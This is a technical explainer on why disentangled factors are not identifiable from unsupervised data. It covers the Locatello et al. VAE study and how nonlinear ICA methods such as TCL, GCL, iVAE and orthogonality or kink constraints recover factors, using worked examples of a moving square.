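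One model of the images draws (a, b) and applies the mixing function $m$. Another draws (a′, b′), rotates them back and then applies $m$. Both produce every image with the same probability, so a perfect fit to $p(o)$ gives no information about $\theta$. Khemakhem and colleagues use this pair to show that a model with a Gaussian prior is not identifiable. The problem affects the VAE, the most common model in the field, because its usual prior is the standard normal.

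If the factors are not Gaussian, rotating them usually makes them statistically dependent. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are uniform on a square, a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, so when one coordinate is near its maximum, the other must be near the middle of its range. Linear ICA, which assumes that each observed signal is a weighted sum of independent factors, uses this dependence to rule out rotated solutions. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the factors in this linear model are identifiable up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

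Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, rederive Comon's theorem by intersecting two sets of maps on codes: those that keep the factors independent, and those that the decoder can undo without leaving its assumed class of functions. If the decoder is linear and every factor has variance 1, the intersection contains the rotations and reflections. Excluding Gaussian factors reduces it to reorderings and sign changes. If the decoder can be any invertible function, it can undo every map, so only independence restricts the choice. Squires and Ravikumar call the remaining set "far too large".

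### Carrying the rotation over to any factors

A nonlinear map can rotate independent factors of any distribution without changing their joint distribution. Khemakhem et al. and Locatello et al. build such a map in the same way, using the cumulative distribution function $F_i(s_i)$, the probability that factor $i$ is at most $s_i$. For a continuous factor, this is its rank in the population, and ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

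1. Replace each factor $s_i$ by its rank $F_i(s_i)$.
2. Turn each rank into a standard normal variable by applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix $A$, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.
4. Apply $\Phi$ to each coordinate to get ranks again, and then $F_i^{-1}$ to return to the original scale.

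Written as one map, this is

$$T = F^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ A \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ F.$$

Only the matrix mixes the coordinates. It acts on independent standard normals, and the results are also independent standard normals, so $T(s)$ has exactly the same distribution as $s$.

Suppose the square's x and y can each take any value between 0 and 10, with all positions equally likely. Dividing x and y by 10 gives two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, so each factor equals its rank. A square at x = 9, y = 5 has factors (0.9, 0.5), which correspond to normal values of 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, and $\Phi(0.91)$ is about 0.82, so the new code for this square is (0.82, 0.82).

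| Position of the square | True factors | Normal values | After rotation | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 9, y = 5 | (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| x = 6, y = 5 | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.25, 0) | (0.18, 0.18) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| x = 9, y = 7 | (0.9, 0.7) | (1.28, 0.52) | (0.54, 1.28) | (0.70, 0.90) |

A horizontal move from x = 9 to x = 6 lowers both latent variables. A vertical move from y = 5 to y = 7 lowers the first and raises the second. The code is entangled, but it is still uniform on the unit square.

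We can check the uniformity near (0.9, 0.5). A tiny increase in the first factor raises both latent variables by 1.07 times as much. A tiny increase in the second lowers one by 0.47 times as much and raises the other by the same amount. The determinant of these four rates is 1.07 × 0.47 + 0.47 × 1.07, or 1 up to rounding, so $T$ preserves area here. $T$ preserves area everywhere because a rotation preserves distance from the origin and hence the normal density, so evenly spread positions give evenly spread codes.

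Unlike the linearly rotated code, this code has a total correlation of exactly 0, so FactorVAE and β-TCVAE give it no extra penalty. Any preference for the true coordinates must come from something else, such as the encoder's noise or the network architecture.

Locatello and colleagues turned the construction into a theorem. Take any $n > 1$ independent factors with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $T$, from the factors' range onto itself, such that $T(s)$ has the same distribution as $s$ and

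$$\frac{\partial T_i(s)}{\partial s_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every latent variable thus responds to every factor. By the chain rule, each derivative is the entry $A_{ij}$ times a positive number, so any orthogonal matrix without zeros is enough for the proof. Locatello and colleagues use $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. This matrix has entries $1 - 2v_i^2$ on the diagonal and $-2v_iv_j$ elsewhere. They set $v_1 = \sqrt{\alpha}$ and every other $v_i = \sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(n-1)}$. Then no entry of $A$ is zero for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5, and each $\alpha$ gives a different matrix. With two factors and $\alpha \approx 0.146$, the result is the 45-degree example with the second variable flipped, so the square at (0.9, 0.5) gets the code (0.82, 0.18).

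This limits what a method can learn from images alone. In one possible world, the true factors are $s$. In another, they are $T(s)$, and the mixing function first undoes $T$. Both worlds produce the same images with the same probabilities, so a method that uses only images learns the same code in both, and that code can be disentangled in at most one of them.

### Independent variables from any data

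An older construction does not require the original factors to be independent. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published it in 1999, and Georges Darmois had used a two-variable version in the early 1950s. In *Independent Component Analysis* (2001), Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja compare it to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular by correcting them one after another.

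Suppose we already have variables $y_1, \dots, y_k$ that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we want to add a variable based on some other quantity $w$. We define

$$y_{k+1} = P(W \leq w \mid y_1, \dots, y_k),$$

where $W$ is the random quantity and $w$ its value in this observation. This is the rank of $w$ among the observations that share the same values of $y_1, \dots, y_k$. Ranks within such a group are uniform whichever group we look at, so $y_{k+1}$ is independent of all the earlier variables. Repeating the step converts any continuous data into independent variables without losing information.

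We can choose which quantity comes first, so for the square we can start with the sum of the two factors. At (0.9, 0.5) the sum is 1.4, and the share of positions with a smaller sum is $1 - 0.6^2/2 = 0.82$. Among positions whose sum is 1.4, the first factor is spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, so a value of 0.9 has rank 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The code for this position is (0.82, 0.83), and the code's two variables are exactly independent over all positions. The first variable is just x + y on a stretched scale, so x + y is independent of this rank even though it is not independent of x − y.

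Khemakhem and colleagues point out that if we apply the construction directly to the observed data, any single measured variable can serve as one of the independent components, which they call absurd. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore distinguish finding some set of independent components, which is always possible, from finding the original sources, which in the nonlinear case requires prior knowledge about the sources or the mixing. The two goals coincide for linear mixtures.

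Hyvärinen and colleagues also report Lin's count of unknowns, which explains why linear mixtures are easier. If factors are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one-factor terms, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. At each point, this gives $n(n-1)/2$ equations for the matrix that describes the mixing near that point. A linear mixture has the same matrix everywhere, so the equations from two points are enough to solve for it. In a nonlinear mixture the matrix changes from point to point, and $n(n-1)/2$ numbers remain undetermined at each point, even if we ignore the scale of the factors. For the square, one number remains undetermined at each position.

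Fitting the data better does not help either. For a noiseless, invertible model whose prior matches the distribution of each latent variable, Khemakhem and colleagues show that the average log-likelihood equals

$$-\,\mathrm{TC}(h) - H(o),$$

where TC is the total correlation and $H(o)$ is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. (They derive the formula for a prior that depends on an auxiliary variable, but the algebra is the same without one.) Any two codes with zero total correlation therefore fit the data equally well.

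### Twelve thousand trained models

The theorem covers arbitrary mixing functions, and real ones may be simpler. A training procedure also has inductive biases, which make some solutions more likely than others, and these could happen to favour the true factors. Locatello and colleagues argue that finding the true factors requires both a model whose biases lead training to particular solutions and data whose structure makes those solutions the right ones. Their experiment tested whether the standard VAE methods have suitable biases in practice.

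They compared six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I, DIP-VAE-II and AnnealedVAE, their name for the version of β-VAE that gradually raises its capacity. They trained each method with six regularisation strengths (the weight on its extra penalty) and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. The data sets were dSprites, three variants of it with random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*, and three image sets of objects or simple 3D scenes. All models had the same convolutional architecture, optimiser and batch size, and ten latent variables. Reproducing the study would take one GPU about two and a half years.

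The factors in every data set were independent, as the methods assume, and uniformly distributed. The study therefore tests whether independence leads to the right code when the true factors are independent.

### Independent samples, correlated means

Most of these methods penalise dependence among the encoder's noisy samples, but after training, researchers usually discard the noise and use the means as the code. Locatello and colleagues measured the total correlation of both the samples and the means by fitting a Gaussian to 10,000 codes. As regularisation strength increased, total correlation generally fell for the samples but rose for the means. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because it directly penalises covariance among the means.

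Noise can hide a correlation. Suppose two latent variables have means with variance 0.1 and correlation 0.9, and the encoder adds noise with variance 0.9 to each. The samples have the same covariance as the means, 0.09, but their variance is 1, so their correlation is only 0.09. The total correlation of the samples is about 0.004 nats, compared with 0.83 nats for the means. A strong penalty pushes latent variables towards small means and large noise, so it can satisfy the independence requirement largely by making the signal small relative to the noise.

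A low value from the Gaussian fit does not establish independence, because the fit, like DIP-VAE's covariance terms, detects only linear dependence.

### How much the method matters

Locatello and colleagues scored every model with six disentanglement measures, including the mutual information gap and the D part of DCI, then tested how well the training settings predicted the scores. On average, the objective alone explained 37% of the variance, and the objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of random draws.

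The figures behind these averages vary widely. For the mutual information gap, the objective alone explained 71% of the variance on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, but only 11% on the noisy version of dSprites. For one score on Cars3D, a set of car images, objective and strength together explained just 4%, so almost all the variation came from the seed.

The score ranges of the six methods overlapped heavily, and none was consistently better. Scores varied enough between runs that a run with a poor hyperparameter setting could beat one with a good setting. FactorVAE's lead over β-VAE on dSprites, which Kim and Mnih had measured with ten seeds per setting, therefore does not establish a general advantage.

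### Choosing a model without labels

Large differences between runs would matter less if researchers could tell which runs were good. But all six scores require the true factors, which nobody has in a real application, so Locatello and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a model without them.

General rules for setting the regularisation strength did not work, because no strength was best across data sets and scores. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, the ELBO and total correlation, did not consistently track the disentanglement scores. This is unsurprising given the constructions above, since an entangled code can match the true one on both total correlation and likelihood.

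The remaining option was to tune a method on a data set with known factors and use the same settings on a new one. In each of 10,000 trials, Locatello and colleagues drew a seed, a score and a data set at random, and picked the setting that scored highest for that combination. They then counted how often a model with this setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

| Score used for the comparison | Same data set | Different data set |
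|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The 80.7% figure shows that settings matter, but reaching it requires labels for the data set being used. On a new data set, the advantage shrinks to a few points above chance. Good settings transferred reliably only between dSprites and its coloured version. Even with perfect settings, a researcher would not know which seeds had produced good models.

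### Whether disentangled codes speed up later learning

A common argument for disentangled codes is that a later learner would need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to predict the true factors from each code. They measured efficiency as the accuracy after 100 examples divided by the accuracy after 10,000.

Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with higher efficiency. They were associated with higher accuracy on the dSprites variants and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, a set of simple 3D scenes. But some of the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains, and a code with more information would allow better predictions regardless of how that information is arranged.

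The clearest positive result came from Shapes3D, where models with a higher mutual information gap or D score were more efficient for one type of classifier, gradient-boosted trees. This makes sense because decision trees split the data on one variable at a time, so they benefit when each factor has its own variable. The efficiency ratio can be misleading. Some AnnealedVAE models scored highly on it for the *Scream* images only because they predicted badly with 100 examples and almost as badly with 10,000.

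### Limits of the study

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. They used only images, mostly synthetic ones, with a small number of discrete factors. They varied only the objective, the regularisation strength and the seed, so a different architecture or number of latent variables might change the results. To avoid bias, they fixed the six strengths for each method in advance, so a method might have done better with other values. They trained β-TCVAE with batches of 64 images, whereas its inventors had used 2,048 but reported that small batches made little difference.

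The negative result on later learning is weak evidence about how useful a disentangled code would be, because the models did not reliably produce one. Codes learned with some labels might give a different result, and the study did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability or fairness.

They encouraged researchers to move away from static, unlabelled images and named three promising directions: learning through interaction, for which they cited Thomas and co-authors; weak supervision, such as knowing which images belong in the same group; and data with a temporal structure. They found the last particularly interesting because nonlinear ICA already had identifiability theorems for it. They also suggested interactive settings as a good place to test whether disentangled codes are useful.

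### What later work kept and what it narrowed

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended their earlier experiment. They trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and reached the same main conclusions. They also reported that the scores disagree systematically, partly because they define disentanglement differently and partly because they estimate the link between factors and latent variables differently. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on the choice of score as well as on the seed.

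Like VAEs, sparse autoencoders can depend on the seed. Researchers use them to extract concepts from the internal activity of neural networks, and Squires and Ravikumar point to studies in which the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data with different seeds, can find very different concepts.

The theorem still stands, and *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) starts from it. Later work has found cases the theorem does not cover by restricting the mixing function. For example, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles and, at each point, stretch all directions equally. The map $T$ from the uniform example is not conformal, since near (0.9, 0.5) it stretches horizontal distances by a factor of about 1.5 and shrinks vertical ones to about two thirds. If the true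 mixing function is conformal, a decoder that undoes $T$ and then applies that function is not conformal, so a model limited to conformal decoders excludes that particular entangled code.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already proved a result of this kind for two factors in 1999, with some further assumptions and up to a rotation. Hyvärinen writes in *Publications by topic* that their negative result applies to data with no temporal structure, for which the solution is highly non-unique. All the constructions above treat each image as a separate random draw. They guarantee that the entangled variables are independent within a single image, but not that one variable is independent of another's value a moment earlier.

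## How nonlinear ICA makes the factors recoverable

The entangled codes in the last section have variables that are independent over the whole collection of images. If we split the collection into groups, and the factors have a different distribution in each group, a code's variables must be independent within every group, and far fewer entangled codes meet this condition. Nonlinear ICA makes factors identifiable in two main ways. One uses such groups, and the other restricts the mixing function or the distribution of the factors so that the entangled codes no longer fit the model.

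### Splitting the images into conditions

An auxiliary variable $u$, which the researcher observes along with each image, defines the groups. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that the factors are independent once we know $u$:

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_i q_i(s_i, u),$$

where $q_i(s_i, u)$ is the log-density of factor $i$ in condition $u$. The condition can be a time index, the previous observation, a class label or the sound that accompanies a picture, and an agent's action can also serve.

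For the square, let $a$ and $b$ be its horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the image, and suppose they are independent normal variables with mean 0. In condition 1, both have variance 1. In condition 2, $a$ has variance 4 and $b$ still has variance 1. A 45-degree rotation gives the code

$$a' = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b' = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}},$$

whose covariance is half the difference between the variances of $a$ and $b$. In condition 1 this is 0, so the rotated code looks as good as the true one. In condition 2 it is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Both rotated variables have variance 2.5 there, so their correlation is 0.6, which rules out the rotated code. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$, the covariance in condition 2 is $1.5 \sin 2\theta$. It vanishes only at multiples of 90 degrees, which merely reorder the factors or flip their signs.

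The conditions have to affect the factors differently. If both variances rose to 4 in condition 2, the components of every rotated code would be independent in both conditions, so the second condition would not help recover the factors.

In this example, the pooled data would also rule out the rotation, because the pooled distribution of $a$ is not normal. They would not rule out the nonlinear codes from the last section.

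### How the mixing function cancels

The learner sees images, not $a$ and $b$, and the unknown mixing function distorts their densities. The density of an image equals the density of its factors divided by the amount by which the mixing function stretches volume at that point:

$$\log p(o \mid u) = \log p(s \mid u) - \log |\det J_m(s)|.$$

The Jacobian $J_m$ is the matrix of the mixing function's derivatives. It depends on where the square is but not on the condition.

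Now suppose we train a classifier to tell which condition an image came from, with equally many images from each. Given enough data and a flexible network, its log-odds approach the log-ratio of the two densities:

$$\log \frac{p(o \mid u = 2)}{p(o \mid u = 1)} = \log \frac{p(s \mid u = 2)}{p(s \mid u = 1)} = \tfrac{3}{8}a^2 - \ln 2.$$

The Jacobian appears in both densities, so it cancels in their ratio. To classify well, the network must compute $a^2$ from the pixels, however complicated the mixing function is. The odds of condition 2 are 1 to 2 for a square at the centre ($a = 0$) and about 15 to 1 at $a = 3$.

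We can exclude the rotated code by restricting the form of the classifier. In rotated coordinates, $a^2$ equals $(a'^2 + b'^2)/2 + a'b'$. If the classifier can only add separate contributions from each latent variable, it cannot produce the product $a'b'$, so it does worse with the rotated code than with the true one.

### Time-contrastive and generalized contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka's time-contrastive learning (TCL) was the first method of this kind for changing distributions. It cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to predict which segment each observation came from. The last hidden layer must then represent whatever differs between segments. For sources whose variance changes, TCL recovers a linear mixture of functions of the sources, such as their squares, and linear ICA then separates these functions.

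Permutation-contrastive learning, a related method, instead trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from pairs matched at random. The method can separate sources that all have the same distribution, provided each depends on its own past in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way.

Hyvärinen and colleagues brought both ideas together in generalized contrastive learning (GCL):

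1. Pair each observation with its true value of $u$.
2. Make a second data set by shuffling the values of $u$ among the observations.
3. Train a classifier to tell true pairs from shuffled ones, with log-odds of the form $\sum_i \psi_i(h_i, u)$, where $h_i$ is a latent variable and each $\psi_i$ is a network.
4. Keep the latent variables as the code.

At the optimum, the Jacobian and the density of $u$ both cancel, leaving

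$$\sum_i \psi_i(h_i, u) = \sum_i q_i(s_i, u) - \log p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the pooled density of the factors. We can treat each true factor $s_i$ as an unknown function of the latent variables and differentiate both sides with respect to two different ones, $h_j$ and $h_k$. The left side becomes zero because none of its terms contains both, so

$$\sum_i \Big[ q_i''\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial h_j}\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial h_k} + q_i'\,\frac{\partial^2 s_i}{\partial h_j\,\partial h_k} \Big] = \frac{\partial^2 \log p(s)}{\partial h_j\,\partial h_k}.$$

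The primes denote derivatives of $q_i$ with respect to $s_i$. The right side does not depend on $u$, so subtracting the equation for one value of $u$ from the equation for another removes it. With $n$ factors, the remaining unknowns are $n$ products of first derivatives and $n$ mixed second derivatives. Using $2n + 1$ values of $u$ gives $2n$ differences, and if these are linearly independent, every unknown must be zero. Each factor then depends on only one latent variable. For the square, this takes five values of $u$.

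This argument requires $u$ to change the shape of each factor's distribution in enough different ways to make the equations independent. If $u$ changes only the variance of a Gaussian factor, $q_i'$ and $q_i''$ are both proportional to the inverse variance, so they always change together and the equations are not independent. In such simple families, GCL recovers the squares of the factors up to a linear mixture, as TCL does.

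In simulations, Hyvärinen and colleagues mixed five sources with a random three-layer network. The sources' variance changed across a two-dimensional grid in one test and across time segments in another. GCL separated the sources about as well as TCL. The proof also requires an invertible encoder, but the experiments did not enforce this.

These theorems assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) derives how many samples GCL needs. This number is proportional to the number of factors and to the inverse square of the permitted error, and it shrinks as $u$ becomes more informative. Simulations matched the predictions about the number of factors and the informativeness of $u$, but more data hardly improved accuracy. The theory predicted that the error would fall in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size, an exponent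 of −0.5. Among 15 configurations, the first in which the error fell at all had an exponent of −0.0014.

### The identifiable VAE

TCL and GCL produce a code but not a model that can generate images. Khemakhem and colleagues transferred the idea to VAEs. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on $u$:

$$p(h \mid u) = \prod_i \frac{Q_i(h_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(h_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

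This is an exponential family. The functions $T_{ij}$ are fixed statistics of a latent variable, the numbers $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ set its distribution in each condition, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the density integrate to one. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ has one statistic, $h^2$, with $\lambda = -1/(2\sigma^2)$. A Gaussian whose mean also changes with $u$ has two, $h$ and $h^2$. The encoder receives $u$ as well as the image, and training maximises the ELBO as usual.

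The main theorem requires a one-to-one mixing function, well-behaved noise and statistics, and $nk + 1$ values of $u$. The differences between the vectors $\lambda(u)$ must form an invertible matrix. If two models then fit the data equally well, their latent variables satisfy

$$T(s) = A\,T(h) + c$$

for an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $c$. For two Gaussian factors with changing variances, $n = 2$ and $k = 1$, so the theorem requires three conditions. The variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) are enough. Relative to the first condition, they change $\lambda$ by (3/8, 0) and (0, 3/8), which form an invertible matrix. The variances (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) are not, because all the changes point in the same direction.

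The proof repeats the cancellation. Subtracting the log-density in one condition from that in another removes the Jacobian and leaves $\tfrac{3}{8}a^2 - \ln 2$. The learned model must assign the same log-ratio to every image, so

$$a^2 = \alpha h_1^2 + \beta h_2^2 + c$$

for some constants. This still allows a mixture, but a smooth, invertible code cannot have both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ different from zero. The left side is flat along the whole line $a = 0$, since its derivatives vanish there. If both constants were non-zero, the right side would be flat only at the single point $h_1 = h_2 = 0$. So $a^2$ depends on one latent variable, and that variable equals $a$ up to scale and sign.

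Khemakhem and colleagues prove the general version. With one statistic per factor, the matrix $A$ reduces to a reordering and rescaling if the statistic is non-monotonic, like $h^2$. With two or more, it does so under mild smoothness conditions.

If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change across conditions, the ambiguity remains. Suppose there are two factors with variance 1, and their means in three conditions are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). After a rotation, the factors are still independent Gaussians with variance 1 in each condition, and only their means differ. A model with the rotated means therefore fits the data equally well. The data then determine the factors only up to a linear mixture.

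Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on five Gaussian sources whose means and variances changed across 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, mixed by a random network. iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while a plain VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover the sources. It also slightly outperformed TCL on the same kind of data. In another test, the mean of one variable changed so much between segments that a classifier could identify the segment without unmixing the sources. TCL then classified well but did not recover the sources, and iVAE did not have this problem.

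The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that the factors can be recovered from such observations.

### Whether real data meet these conditions

Conditional independence is an assumption about hidden factors, so researchers can't check it before training, but afterwards they can test whether the learned variables are independent within each condition. Dependence would show that the model or the training had failed. Independence is weaker evidence that they succeeded, especially with few conditions, because the variables can be independent in a few conditions by chance. It's easier to check whether $u$ varies enough, since iVAE estimates $\lambda(u)$ for every condition.

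Computing $u$ from the observation can break the assumption that the factors are independent given $u$, and Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against it. For example, if we group the square's images by whether the square lies above or below the diagonal, $x$ and $y$ become dependent within each group even if they were independent before.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE and TCL on real data by using brain scans to infer which parts of the hippocampal region influence which others. Nobody knows the true sources in these scans, so the test could not measure recovery directly. Both methods inferred some links that anatomy rules out. The two wrong links from iVAE corresponded to indirect effects, whereas TCL's errors had no such explanation.

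### Limiting how factors change the image

Many image collections come without a suitable $u$. In that case, researchers can restrict the mixing function. Luigi Gresele and co-workers proposed one such restriction in 2021, under the name independent mechanism analysis (IMA). Each column of the Jacobian lists how fast every pixel changes as one factor changes, and IMA requires the columns to be orthogonal:

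$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_i} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

This describes how factors affect the image and says nothing about how often their values occur together.

A square with slightly soft edges satisfies the condition. Moving it right brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens those along its left. Moving it up brightens the top edge and darkens the bottom. The two movements affect the same pixels only at the four corners. The product of the two changes is positive at two corners and negative at the other two, so the products sum to zero. A slanted parallelogram does not satisfy the condition, because moving it in either direction changes the pixels along its slanted sides, and the products there do not cancel. Horizontal and vertical position are still its natural factors, so whether the condition holds depends on the shape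 as well as on the factors.

For the square, orthogonality alone does not exclude the code (x + y, x − y), whose columns are also orthogonal because the square's sides are equal. Independence excludes it, because its variables are dependent when positions are uniform. The nonlinear code from the last section has independent variables, but orthogonality excludes it because its columns meet at more than 130 degrees near the position (0.9, 0.5).

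Researchers have worked out how restricted the mixing function must be for independent factors to be identifiable. The table gives the results from *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022).

| Mixing function | What it preserves | Are the factors identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Straight lines | Yes, if at most one is Gaussian |
| Conformal | All angles | Yes, under mild conditions on the sources |
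| Orthogonal columns | Right angles between the factors' directions | Only locally |
| Volume-preserving | Volume | No |
| Any smooth invertible function | Nothing in particular | No |

Conformal maps make the factors recoverable because they are rigid. Between spaces of the same dimension, when that dimension is at least three, they consist only of shifts, rotations, rescalings and inversions, so there are few alternatives to exclude. Volume-preserving maps are far more flexible. We can mix the factors without changing their distribution, and the resulting map still preserves volume, so volume preservation alone does not make the factors recoverable.

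Orthogonal maps lie in between. A local result shows that if the mixing function is fixed near the boundary of the factors' range, no smooth deformation in the interior keeps both the columns of its Jacobian orthogonal and the distribution of images the same. This does not rule out isolated alternatives that no smooth deformation reaches. Known exceptions include observations with a rotationally symmetric distribution, where polar coordinates, or any rotated version of them, can supply independent factors with orthogonal columns.

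### The bias in a VAE's encoder

VAEs sometimes find the true factors without an auxiliary variable, and their prior cannot explain why. In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) traced one reason to the encoder. A standard encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable, so its distribution for an image has a diagonal covariance matrix.

If the decoder's own noise has a small standard deviation $1/\gamma$, the codes that could have produced a given image form a small cloud with covariance of about

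$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\,(J^\top J)^{-1},$$

where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. The encoder can match this cloud only if $J^\top J$ is diagonal, which means that the columns of $J$ are orthogonal. Otherwise, the ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood. Reizinger and colleagues proved that, as the decoder's noise vanishes, the shortfall with the best possible encoder approaches

$$c = \sum_k \log \lVert J_k \rVert - \log |\det J|,$$

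where $J_k$ is column $k$. This is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the columns are orthogonal.

For two factors, $c$ is $-\ln \sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the columns. The nonlinear entangled code therefore adds about 0.3 nats to a VAE's loss for a square near (0.9, 0.5), although its total correlation is zero. The linearly rotated code adds nothing because its columns are still orthogonal, so the plain VAE objective earlier scored it the same as the true code.

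Reizinger and colleagues tested this on images. They trained an ordinary VAE on rendered shapes with four factors, using a prior from the same family as the factors' true distribution. They left out shape, because it is discrete, and rotation, because symmetric shapes look the same at several angles. The best model recovered horizontal position, vertical position and colour with correlations of about 0.99 each, and size with 0.93. The MCC rose as the columns became more orthogonal during training.

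They suspect they succeeded because the mixing function for these images is close to orthogonal, and that the mixing functions for the data in Locatello and colleagues' large study were not. The theory also assumes as many latent variables as pixels and an unlimited encoder, and neither assumption holds for image models. A researcher can measure $c$ for a trained decoder, but not for the true mixing function.

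### Identifiability from orthogonal columns

The 2022 results left open whether orthogonality makes factors identifiable globally. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* proves that it does for independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, under two further conditions. First, the mixing function must remain smooth and invertible up to the edge of the factors' range. This excludes polar coordinates, which collapse a whole edge of that range to one point. Second, the model class must have no "purely joint variation", meaning that any interaction between latent variables must already show up when we vary them one at a time. The paper presents this condition as part of the definition of a factor, so the theorem rests partly on that definition. The theorem also covers dependent factors, as long as every combination of values can occur.

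The accompanying experiments used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks with an exactly computable likelihood. They covered 720 trained models, with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Adding a penalty on $c$ greatly improved recovery, often making it nearly perfect. The penalty measures only orthogonality, so these tests do not show how much the condition on joint variation matters.

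Ordinary flows do not disentangle, although their likelihood also penalises total correlation. This suggests that the diagonal noise in a β-VAE's encoder contributes something that the prior does not. To test this, the paper replaced the diagonal encoder with a more flexible, flow-based one and left the rest of the β-VAE unchanged. The table gives averages over ten seeds for two of the scores.

| Model | D, dSprites | MIG, dSprites | D, Shapes3D | MIG, Shapes3D |
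|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal encoder | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| β-VAE, flow encoder | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The scores fell on both data sets, which supports the role of orthogonality. But the diagonal version was unreliable. Its D score on Shapes3D had a standard deviation of 0.30 across seeds, and its scores on dSprites were low. A flow encoder may also affect training, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of orthogonality.

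### Factors that affect different pixels

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors entirely by how they act on the observation. It treats orthogonal columns as one of several possible criteria and examines others that do not require statistical independence.

Their strictest criterion requires that no two factors change the same pixel. This suits scenes of objects that do not overlap, but it fails for the two coordinates of one square. Moving a 2×2 square one pixel right switches off its left column, and moving it one pixel up switches off its bottom row, so the bottom-left pixel changes in both cases.

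A looser criterion allows the two sets of pixels to overlap as long as neither contains the other, which is true here. The mixed code fails this criterion because, in a smooth version of the image, changing x + y alone affects the same pixels on all four edges as changing x − y alone.

Matthes and colleagues prove that factors meeting the looser criterion are identifiable under three conditions. No factor may split into smaller parts that also meet the criterion. The learned decoder must have no more non-zero derivatives than the true one. Finally, derivatives must not cancel by coincidence, so that each latent variable changes every pixel that any of its underlying factors changes. These conditions ensure that the factors are separated near each point, and the result extends to their whole range if that range has no holes or gaps. The result does not depend on how often each position occurs.

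Researchers can count the pixels that each latent variable of a trained decoder changes, but not the pixels that a hidden factor changes. Some natural factors clearly violate the criterion. Overall brightness, for example, affects every pixel of a visible object, so the pixels it affects include all those affected by the object's horizontal or vertical position.

### Factors with a kink in their distribution

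Another approach restricts the sources as well as the mixing function. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, consider sources with a known density whose slope jumps at some point. The standard example is the Laplace density, which is proportional to $e^{-|s|}$ and has a sharp peak at 0. The mixing function must be real analytic, meaning that near each point it equals its Taylor series at that point. Polynomials, exponentials and networks with analytic activation functions such as tanh have this property.

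Suppose a code $h$ has the same distribution as the true factors $s$. If $\rho$ is the density of one source and $J_h$ the Jacobian of the map from $s$ to $h$, then

$$\sum_i \log \rho(s_i) - \sum_i \log \rho(h_i) = \log |\det J_h(s)|.$$

The right side is smooth, so every kink in the first sum must cancel against a kink in the second. If the square's coordinates have Laplace distributions around the centre, the first sum has kinks along the lines $x = 0$ and $y = 0$. A 45-degree rotation would put the second sum's kinks along the diagonals, where they can't cancel those in the first. Manring and Huang show that the only codes whose kinks cancel everywhere are reorderings of the factors, with possible sign changes and shifts.

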